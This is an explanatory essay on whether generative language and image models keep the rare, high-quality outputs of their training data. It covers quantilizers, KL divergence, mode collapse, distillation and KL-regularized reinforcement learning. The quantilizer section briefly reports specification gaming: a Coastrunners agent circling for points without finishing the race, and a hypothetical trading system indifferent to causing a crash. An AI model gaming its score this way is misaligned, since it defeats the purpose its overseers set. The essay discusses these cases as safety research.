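# Whether learned generative models keep the rare outputs of the data they imitate

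## Distribution tails and why limited optimization depends on them

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as texts, images or pieces of music, and then produces new ones. It learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. The tail of the distribution consists of the outputs that are individually improbable. Few training examples fall in the tail, so the model has little to learn it from and may give rare outputs less probability than they had in the data.

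That possibility matters for an AI safety proposal. Developers would train a model to imitate human researchers, sample many imitations from it, and use one of the better ones without searching hard for the best. They would limit the search because a hard search against an imperfect measure of quality can turn up outputs that score well and are harmful. But the plan yields excellent research only if the model sometimes produces it, and excellent research is rare even among humans.

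### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, works on text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over complete strings, where a string is a finite sequence of symbols. In practice the symbols are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Nobody could store a list of all possible strings, so the model works from left to right. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including a special symbol that ends the text. The probability of a whole string y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of these steps:

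p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

Sampling from the model means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) points out that this is easy to do one token at a time, adding each token to the text before drawing the next and stopping when the end symbol is drawn. A user's prompt is the beginning of the text, so each prompt has its own distribution over continuations. Over many draws, each continuation appears about as often as its probability implies.

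Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate a single decoding step with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, to which a model gives the scores 3, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. This gives about 71% for a, 26% for b and 3.5% for c. Users can set a "temperature", which divides the scores before this calculation. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so the rare token loses most of its probability while the most common one gains. Greedy decoding goes further and always takes the top-scoring token.

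*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the mode of a distribution as its most probable outcome, either a single token or a whole text, and notes that a randomly drawn whole text is almost never the mode. An example from *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), 20 tosses of a coin that comes up heads 70% of the time, shows why. The most likely single sequence is 20 heads in a row, yet its probability is only 0.08%. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 of them, and together with the sequences that have 13 or 15 heads they account for more than half of the probability. The word "mode" therefore also applies to a *kind* of output with high probability, such as "about 14 heads", even where each output of that kind is improbable.

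A language model's output distribution depends on its stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of varied data, a stage called pre-training that produces the base model. A language model learns to predict text at this stage, so the base model is the closest thing there is to a plain imitation of what people have written. Post-training covers everything after that, including further training on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for desirable outputs. The rewards may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical answer. Post-training changes the distribution on purpose, and there is no general reason to expect it to leave the tail unchanged.

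A human prior is a learned distribution over what human authors or researchers would produce, used as the starting point for selection. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) treats neural networks as a proxy for a hypothetical "human language model", the unknown distribution that people's own language follows. We don't know the true probability that a mathematician would write a given proof, so we can't directly check whether a model assigns that proof the right probability.

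### What "rare" can mean

People call outputs rare for at least three reasons, and a model can keep outputs that are rare in one sense while losing those that are rare in another.

A rare output may be a particular improbable string. Nearly every long text is rare in this sense, even a dull one, just as every particular sequence of coin flips with 14 heads is. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the pair "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", which describe the same event. A model that always chose the second wording would lose the first, but most readers would not miss it.

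The output may instead belong to an uncommon kind. For example, most people who know a proof that there are infinitely many primes know Euclid's, which multiplies the primes on any finite list and adds one to get a number with a prime factor not on the list. Far fewer would give Euler's proof, which shows that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on) grows without limit, which would be impossible if there were finitely many primes. If a model always answers with Euclid's argument in varied, excellent prose, its outputs are high in quality and diverse as strings, but they no longer include Euler's kind of proof.

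An output can also be rare because of its quality. A proof, whatever its method, may be so much shorter or more illuminating than the known ones that mathematicians adopt it. A model could use Euler's route exactly as often as human mathematicians do and still never produce a proof that good, and counting methods would not show that such proofs were missing. A model could also drop every unusual method and still occasionally write the best version of the usual one that anybody has seen.

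Which outputs are in the tail therefore depends on how outputs are sorted. On any sorting, most of the tail is worthless, including garbled sentences, wrong proofs and bad, eccentric plans. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) measure the information in a text by the negative logarithm of its probability. They propose that human-like text carries an amount of information close to the average for natural strings (the entropy of the distribution), and that text with far less information (too probable) or far more (too improbable) is undesirable. An *exceptional* output is both rare and of very high quality. Exceptional research is rare in quality but only sometimes of an uncommon kind, so applying the results of an experiment that counts strings or kinds to exceptional research requires a further argument.

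### Low probability and zero probability

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that, because softmax never yields exactly zero, a language model gives positive probability to every finite text its generation rules permit. Even a very poor model can therefore in principle produce every proof that fits in its output. This is nearly useless, because, as they also observe, many correct answers lie so deep in the tail that no realistic number of samples would reveal them.

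How far into the tail a user can reach depends on the number of draws. If a model produces a certain kind of output with probability s on each independent draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at one in 1,000, a thousand draws give about a 63% chance. If s falls to one in 100,000, the chance drops to about 1%, and it would take 100,000 draws to bring it back to 63%. The output is still in the model's support, but that makes little practical difference to a user limited to a thousand draws.

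Many systems give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero by discarding them before sampling, for instance by keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens. With k set to 2 in the three-token example, the probability of c falls from 3.5% to zero, and any text that requires c at that point becomes impossible to generate unless the cutoff is changed. If the probability of c were only lowered, drawing more samples could in principle still produce such a text.

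### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to AI systems that maximize a score. She worried that designers can seldom write down a score that covers everything they care about. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that earned points by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, *New paper* (2015), gives a graver example, in which a system is told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. In a later post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor explained why stronger optimization makes such failures more likely. A score can be accurate on average over the things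 people ordinarily do and still be wildly wrong about something they almost never do. For example, overestimating an action by a million points raises the average error by only one point if the action has a probability of one in a million. A maximizer picks the action with the highest score, and that score may well be an error of this sort. One way to reduce this risk is to choose a good action, not necessarily the best, from among those humans take often enough for the score's average accuracy to be informative about them.

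A quantilizer returns a random output from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, as ranked by a score. In Carey's formal version, every output above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by q, every output below it gets zero, and a rule for the borderline case makes the total come to one. At q = 1 the procedure is pure imitation. As q shrinks toward zero it turns into a maximizer over the support of the base distribution. (A base distribution need not come from a base model, though a base model could supply one.)

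Suppose q is 0.01 and the base distribution is a model's imitation of human researchers. An approximate quantilizer draws 1,000 research plans from the model, ranks them by score, and picks one of the top ten at random. If one of the 1,000 plans is harmful but mistakenly gets the highest score, a maximizer would always choose it, the quantilizer would choose it one time in ten, and a random draw from the 1,000 would choose it one time in a thousand. The quantilizer is therefore 100 times as likely as a random draw to choose the harmful plan. That factor equals 1/q, the most by which a quantilizer can multiply the expected harm of relying on its base distribution.

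If one of the thousand plans is brilliant and the score places it among the ten, it also has a one in ten chance of being chosen. A quantilizer can make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, and this limit applies to hidden excellence as well as hidden harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. If the heap also contained one superb apple, this method would very likely miss it.

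*Embedded Agency* also discusses where trusted distributions come from. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests one source, a generative model trained on human text and prompted with the words of a good person about to describe how to carry out the task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person. Prompting for an "extremely capable" person should raise that level, and selecting among many samples might match an able biologist on the best day of their career. The post treats each such step as trading trust for capability, because there is less reason to trust outputs further from ordinary human behaviour, and some of them may imitate something other than a human.

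### The rate that selection needs

Let h be the rate at which human researchers produce exceptional work on a problem, and let m be the rate at which a model of those researchers does. The argument doesn't depend on the value of h, which surely varies with the field and the bar for exceptional work. A quantilizer returns exceptional work with probability at most m/q, and reaches that figure only if the score ranks the exceptional work in the top fraction q of outputs. If m equals h, mild selection does as well with the model as it would with the researchers. If m is a hundredth of h, matching that performance may take selection too strong to call mild, because q must be a hundred times smaller. This requires about a hundred times as many samples and makes the limit on harm a hundred times looser.

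How much such a loss matters still depends on h. If exceptional work is fairly common among humans, a model could lose most of it and still produce enough to find, but if it is extremely rare, a quantilizer with a cautious q would fail to find it even with a perfect imitation. Between those cases, whether mild selection can find exceptional work depends on the ratio of m to h. Training can lower or raise that ratio. A model may learn the tail poorly, settle on a few of the many acceptable answers (mode collapse), or degrade from training on earlier models' output (model collapse). Rewards for correct answers, by contrast, are meant to make good outputs more common than they were in the data.

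## Language models trained on a language whose true probabilities are known

Calculating the ratio of m to h for some kind of output requires both the model's probability and the human probability, and the human probability is unknown. Counting how often a sentence appears in human text doesn't help, because most sentences longer than a few words have never occurred before. For example, we can be fairly sure that no text contains the sentence that a certain pond in a Montreal park is full to the brim with Diet Coke, or a particular string of scrambled half-words. Both have a count of zero, though any English speaker would call the first far more likely.

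The pond example comes from LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell's *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). They avoided the problem by replacing English with an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained GPT-2-medium, a model design OpenAI released in 2019, from random starting weights on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They then treated this model as the language. Its sentences are those the model produces when sampled (at a temperature of 0.85 in most of the experiments), and a sentence's true probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. The question "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, and a 13-word remark about fisheries and a financial crisis has a probability of about one in a billion billion.

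Next they trained new models on samples from this language. These learners were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. For each test sentence x they computed

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_L is the true probability in the language and p_M is the learner's. An error of zero means an exact match. With natural logarithms, −2.3 means that the learner gives the sentence a tenth of the probability it should have, and −4.6 means a hundredth. For a single output, this is the logarithm of the ratio of m to h.

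The set-up favoured the learners. The GPT-2 models belonged to the same family as the language itself, whereas nobody knows what process generates English.

### Too little probability for rare sentences, too much for junk

After training on 1 million sentences, both the LSTM and the GPT-2 models gave too little probability to most of the 500,000 new sentences they were tested on, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

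Part of this result is guaranteed mathematically. Any imperfect learner will, on average, underestimate the probability of sentences drawn from the language, because the average shortfall is the forward KL divergence (discussed in the next section), which is positive for any imperfect learner. The experiment was needed to find out how the shortfall varies with rarity and where the missing probability goes.

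Rare sentences tend to be long, but small errors adding up over more tokens can't fully explain the models' errors on them. LeBrun and colleagues estimated the accumulated error by multiplying the average error per token by the sentence's length, and the actual errors on longer sentences were larger than this estimate.

By about the fifth pass through the original million sentences, GPT-2-medium had almost exactly recovered their true probabilities, including those of rare sentences, but it still underestimated the probabilities of sentences it had not seen. The researchers then trained models on 30 million sentences, drawing a fresh 500,000 for each of 60 rounds. For most of the distribution, the error shrank and then levelled off before training ended, and the models still underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences. Models pretrained on real web text showed the same pattern. A plateau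 at 30 million sentences doesn't rule out slow gains from billions more.

The researchers found that the learner did not overestimate the most common sentences, so the missing probability had not gone to them. They then made 30 successive random edits to each of the 500,000 test sentences, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. The learner's estimates were about right after some edits and too high after more. Among strings equally improbable in the language, the learner gave too little probability to sentences the language had produced and too much to heavily scrambled ones. It also gave too much to strings of random tokens.

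The learned model thus gave too little probability to good rare sentences and too much to junk. Measuring only the tail's total probability could miss this, since the excess on junk can offset the shortfall on good sentences. The paper concluded that such models tend to spread probability too evenly over the possible strings. This is nearly the opposite of mode collapse, but it still left good rare sentences with too little probability.

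The authors acknowledged that they didn't know how far their artificial languages differ from natural ones, which probably have more structure. They suspected that having less structure made the task easier, because the learners did better on versions of the language that spread probability more widely. A "good" sentence here is only one that the artificial language produces, and one of its samples mentions a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". The experiment therefore can't show whether excellent sentences lose more probability than mediocre ones that are equally rare.

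### How much probability belongs to things nobody has seen

The learners' errors were on sentences missing from their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines the "missing mass" of such unseen items as the probability that a new draw will be one of them. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the fraction of the sample consisting of items that occurred exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this estimation problem during the Second World War while studying the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

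Suppose 300 of 1,000 draws are items that occurred only once. If we set aside one draw at random, its item is absent from the other 999 only if the draw is one of those 300, which has a 30% chance. The next draw from the source has almost the same chance of being new, so the missing mass is about 30%.

LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to real web text. For sequences of three or more tokens, the chance of drawing a new one was still substantial after more than 10 million draws. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, explain why this chance falls so slowly. In many collections of text, the i-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The share of items seen once in a sample of size m then falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). They measured α at about 1.1 for a collection of stories and 1.5 for computer programs, so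 ten times as much data cuts the share by only about a fifth for stories but by more than half for programs.

The estimate gives the total probability of new outputs but not the probability of each one. For example, it might show that 30% of the next outputs will be new, but not whether an elegant new proof is more likely than a garbled one. A model has to infer that from patterns in its training data, and the learners in the 2022 experiment inferred it wrongly.

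### Why training corrects rare errors only weakly

Ordinary training penalizes a model by −log p for each observed token, where p is the probability the model gave it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that this penalty approaches infinity as p approaches zero, so a model does best to put a little probability on everything. They describe a language model as a mixture:

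model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × a nearly uniform distribution

If λ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a probability of only about 2 in 10 million, but together the wrong tokens get about 1% at every step. A text of 200 tokens then has roughly an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong token, and a single nonsensical token can disrupt everything after it.

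The penalty is severe for a probability of zero and very mild for one that is merely much too low. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in 100 million. When the event occurs, the penalty is 18.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) and should have been 13.8. But that happens once in a million draws, so the average penalty rises by

10⁻⁶ × ln 100 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats

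The net penalty is a little lower still, because the model can give the freed probability to other events. For comparison, in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026), the choice of optimizer changed a small language model's average penalty by about 0.14 nats, some 30,000 times as much.

If 100,000 such events together make up a tenth of the distribution, however, underweighting all of them a hundredfold adds nearly half a nat to the loss, which would be hard to miss. Training therefore pushes a model to get the tail's total weight right, along with patterns that many rare outputs share, but puts very little pressure on any particular small part of the tail. Exceptional research would be a very small part, so the loss would barely increase if a model gave it the wrong probability. The model might still give it the right probability if the same habits of thought appear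 in more ordinary work.

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, can make rare tokens even rarer in the model's output. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each adjustment by a running average of recent adjustment sizes. When a rare token appears, it produces a large upward correction, which immediately raises the average and so shrinks the correction itself. The many small downward corrections between appearances shrink less. Kar trained a small language model on a synthetic language with known probabilities. With a common Adam setting, rare tokens ended up at a geometric average of about a fifteenth of their true frequency. Extending the running average over more past steps raised this to 94%. Plain gradient descent reached about 80%, and Kar attributes the shortfall to unfinished training.

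Nobody has shown that this bias matters in large models. Kar notes that pre-training with millions of tokens per batch would expose only extremely rare tokens to it, though fine-tuning in small batches could expose many more. Abandoning Adam would also have a drawback. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words more slowly than frequent ones, and that this gap is smaller with Adam.

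### What temperature and top-p sampling throw away

People seldom sample from a language model exactly as trained because the tail of its distribution contains junk. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that direct sampling from GPT-2-large produced incoherent text. The paper blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together too common. One symptom was the samples' higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token, under the model. Direct samples scored 22.7 and human text 12.4.

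Their remedy was top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier three-token example, setting p to 0.95 has the same effect as keeping the top two tokens. With p at 0.95, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.1, close to that of human text. Lowering the temperature is a gentler alternative, since it makes rare tokens less likely without removing them.

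Both methods keep or discard a token based only on the probability the model gives it, so they remove good rare tokens along with the junk. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that begins with "Donald". GPT-2-large gives "Trump" a 96% chance of coming next, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other next token, including the surnames of other Donalds. They proposed a cutoff that adapts to how widely the probability is spread. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token sampled has a true probability above zero, but this doesn't guarantee that good tokens are kept.

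A better cutoff may not be enough. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models. In one test, they forced a model to use various next tokens, let it finish the text each time, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so any cutoff would either admit invalid tokens or exclude valid ones. Larger models were only slightly better. A model asked to name a random US state, however, did rank the valid tokens first.

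These losses multiply over a text. If a cutoff removes 20% of the good continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% of the good texts remain possible. Sampling without a cutoff keeps all of them possible, but it also keeps all the junk, which a later selection step must remove.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

The 2022 experiment used models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which are tiny by 2026 standards. No one seems to have directly repeated it on large models, so its finding about rare sentences is best read as a historical result about small ones.

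The closest test at larger scale is by Cao and colleagues, who studied models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used real human text, whose true probabilities are unknown, so they compared how improbable a model's own samples were, on average, with how improbable human text was under the same model. For a perfect imitation the two averages would be equal. Base models' samples were too improbable, increasingly so as the text went on, and model size made little difference for encyclopedia articles and stories. At one of the rates of improvement they discuss, cutting the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data, though models improved considerably faster on code.

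This suggests that the excess of junk persists in much larger models. It doesn't show that good rare sentences still get too little probability, because the measure is an average over whole texts. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, instead made the largest models' samples too predictable. It also made the models fit human text less well.

Counts of rare words are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. *GRAFT* (2026) tested a family of diffusion language models, which refine a whole text from noise instead of writing it from left to right. These models used rare words at only 0.33 to 0.65 times the human rate under every setting tried, and the shortfall for the rarest words did not shrink as the models grew from 105 million to 652 million parameters. But changing only the decoding rule took a single GPT-2 model from almost no rare words to 1.27 times the human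 rate. A shortage of rare words in a model's output may therefore be weak evidence about what the model learned.

Other recent work suggests that language models need not be too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the rate in the population it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and one below 1 means it is too diverse.

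The researchers first trained thousands of small models on synthetic languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too diverse when they had the least data and mostly too narrow when they had more. The researchers then fine-tuned four existing models on answers to opinion surveys. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, but after about 3,000 examples all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity, two models began too diverse and two too narrow, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward the human level.

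This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs, and that enough human examples can correct errors in either direction. It is weak evidence about the tail, because the chance that two answers match depends mostly on the common answers. Suppose 10,000 answers each have a probability of one in a million, together making up 1% of the distribution. If a model almost never gives these answers and spreads their probability proportionally over the common ones, its ratio is about 1.02, so it would count as well calibrated by this measure despite having lost nearly all of its rarest answers.

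## Training objectives that favour the most common outputs

A base model's training objective penalizes it for giving too little probability to text that people wrote, which usually leads it to produce too much junk. Some post-training objectives mainly penalize the junk instead, so a model can score almost perfectly on them while hardly ever producing the rarest good outputs.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

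Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the target distribution and q(y) is its probability under the model, the divergence has two directions:

forward KL = KL(target‖model) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

reverse KL = KL(model‖target) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero if the model matches the target exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, while reverse KL averages over the model's own.

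Suppose the target gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A model never produces C and keeps A and B in the same ratio, so their probabilities rise to about 0.909 and 0.091. Forward KL is infinite, because the term for C is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0). In reverse KL, the term for C is weighted by the model's probability, which is zero. The model's probabilities for A and B are each too high by a factor of 1/0.99, so reverse KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

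If the model instead keeps A, B and C in proportion but gives 1% of its probability to D, nonsense that the target never produces, the results swap. Forward KL is about 0.01 nats and reverse KL is infinite. This is why researchers call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". Minimizing forward KL favours a model that covers everything the target produces, even if it also produces some nonsense, whereas minimizing reverse KL favours one that avoids nonsense, even if it covers only the target's main modes.

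The infinite penalty applies only when the model gives an output a probability of exactly zero. If the model gives C a probability of one in 10,000, a hundredth of the right value, forward KL is 0.036 nats and reverse KL is 0.009. Neither direction penalises this error much, but the forward KL penalty is about four times as large.

Ordinary language-model training minimizes forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that a model fully trained this way has a higher average entropy than the target (its next tokens are less predictable), by exactly the remaining forward KL. The OLMo 2 language models fitted this prediction closely. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to give probability to outputs outside the data rather than be overconfident about common tokens, which is consistent with LeBrun and colleagues' finding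 of junk outputs.

The direction of the KL divergence matters less if the model can match its target. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce both peaks under either objective. But real models have limited size and training, and once a model has dropped C, restoring it lowers reverse KL by only 0.01 nats.

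### Image generators that left out modes

Mode collapse became a well-known problem in the 2010s with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of image generator introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In theory, the original objective corresponds to a compromise between the two directions of KL. In practice, the generator gets feedback only on the images it makes, so it gets no direct signal about which kinds of image it is leaving out.

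Earlier theoretical work had shown that a GAN could come close to its best possible score while producing fairly few distinct images, if its discriminator was limited in size. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether this happens in real GANs. They used the birthday paradox to estimate the number of distinct images, since hundreds of thousands of images are too many to check by eye. In a group of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator makes N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate.

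For each batch, a program picked the 20 most similar pairs of images, and the researchers checked these for near-duplicates. Two GANs trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities had at least an even chance of repeating a face in a batch of about 400, which suggests they could produce no more than about 160,000 distinct faces. A third design needed batches of 1,000 to reach the same odds, which suggests about a million. A GAN trained on small pictures of everyday objects repeated itself within 50 images of cars or frogs. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorized their data. In another, rough test, diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off.

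Arora and Zhang acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a generator that produces few images from one that produces many but repeats one of them often. A generator that gave one image a 10% probability and spread the rest over a vast number of others would probably repeat itself within 20 samples. Arora and Zhang regard this as a failure too. The test is also nearly useless for detecting the loss of rare outputs. If a generator lost the rarest 1% of faces, the batch size needed to find a duplicate would change by only about 1%.

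A GAN from the following year was only partly better. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) estimated that its generator could make about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the number it had trained on. That ratio was higher than for two of the three face generators that Arora and Zhang tested, but the third made about five times as many faces as it had trained on. The new training set was also a tenth the size of the earlier one, so the estimated total was lower than for any of the three. Developers have since largely replaced GANs with diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from real images. Every training image contributes to that objective, whether or not the model would have generated anything like it. The objective is therefore closer to forward KL, and there is less reason to expect missing modes, but rare images may still appear at the wrong rate.

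### On-policy distillation of language models

Language-model developers now use reverse KL on purpose in distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, the teacher. In the older form of distillation, the student is trained on text the teacher generated, which amounts to minimizing forward KL. The student is therefore not trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores every token. The score is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, so training the student to raise its scores minimizes reverse KL one token at a time.

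Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents mode-seeking as an advantage, because the student learns one good way to behave instead of spreading its probability over several worse ones. The method also needs less computation than reinforcement learning. According to figures the paper quotes from Qwen3's developers, on-policy distillation raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55% to 74% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 68% in about 18,000. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models whose developers have adopted the method.

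The teacher model scores only what the student model generates. If the student never starts Euler's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the teacher cannot score that proof, however often the teacher would have used it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore recommends starting with ordinary fine-tuning, which can teach the student tokens it would not have generated.

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured a substantial loss of diversity between a teacher model and its student on competition mathematics. The teacher's next-token predictions were highly uncertain (an entropy of at least 1) 18.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the student's. Such uncertainty often occurs where a solution could go several ways.

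Reverse KL causes most of this drop in entropy. Zucchet and Linderman varied the direction of the KL and the use of the student's own texts separately, with a small Qwen3 student and three larger teachers. They ran each combination only once, but forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it every time. Using the student's own texts raised entropy slightly.

Jin and colleagues kept reverse KL and added forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain. For their largest student, this raised pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, by about 5 percentage points on average. In tests of a smaller student, the advantage on the harder problems grew with the number of attempts. Forward KL alone mostly gave slightly lower single-attempt accuracy than reverse KL alone. But adding forward KL does little for the tail, because the added term covers only the teacher's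 16 most likely tokens. The researchers set this limit because they didn't want to train a small student to match the unlikely ones.

Higher entropy doesn't show that a model keeps the rare outputs of its data. The language models that LeBrun and colleagues trained had too much entropy and still gave too little probability to good rare sentences.

### What reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for

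In reinforcement learning, a model π produces an output y and gets a reward R(y). Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The reference then plays the part of the target, and the usual penalty is reverse KL. Training maximizes

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is an average over the model's outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. The two parts combine into one average:

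J(π) = −β E_π[ln π(y) − ln(π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values needn't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes this:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means that the best possible model is π*. Training of this kind therefore minimizes reverse KL toward a new target, which the reference model, the reward and β determine together. Z cancels out when we compare two outputs:

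π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β]

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from this ratio that small differences in reward can become enormous differences in probability. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the output with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. With β at 0.1 the factor would be only 2.7, but the model would also keep producing many bad outputs.

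They also conclude that outputs with the same reward, such as two correct answers to a mathematics problem, keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, because the exponential factor is then 1. Suppose a model asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes gives Euclid's proof 9% of the time, Euler's 0.01% of the time, and otherwise a wrong proof. Correct proofs earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With a very weak penalty, the ideal result is 99.9% Euclid and 0.11% Euler, so Euler's proof is still 900 times rarer than Euclid's.

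The rare proof has nevertheless become 11 times more common. With these rewards and a weak penalty, π* is almost the same as the reference distribution restricted to correct answers, which is also what a quantilizer would sample from if q equalled the share of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues call such a lopsided result mode collapse, but the objective only preserves the existing ratio between the rare proof and the common one.

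A rare output can become more likely than a common one if its reward is high enough. The two are equally likely when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. At a β of 0.001, an output that was a million times rarer needs a reward only 0.014 higher to become equally likely. The same exponential that suppresses slightly lower-scoring outputs would therefore strongly favour exceptional ones if they received higher rewards. But a reward based only on whether a proof is correct gives a brilliant proof no advantage over an ordinary correct one.

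### Why real training can narrow further

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which it had preferred from the start. The formula alone would have preserved that preference without strengthening it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can exaggerate it. They analysed a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes and learns by small steps toward a higher average reward, with no KL penalty. The ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

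d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where the advantage a is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and everything else is wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6. The first gets a push of 0.18 and the second only 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead although both are equally good, simply because the model samples it more often.

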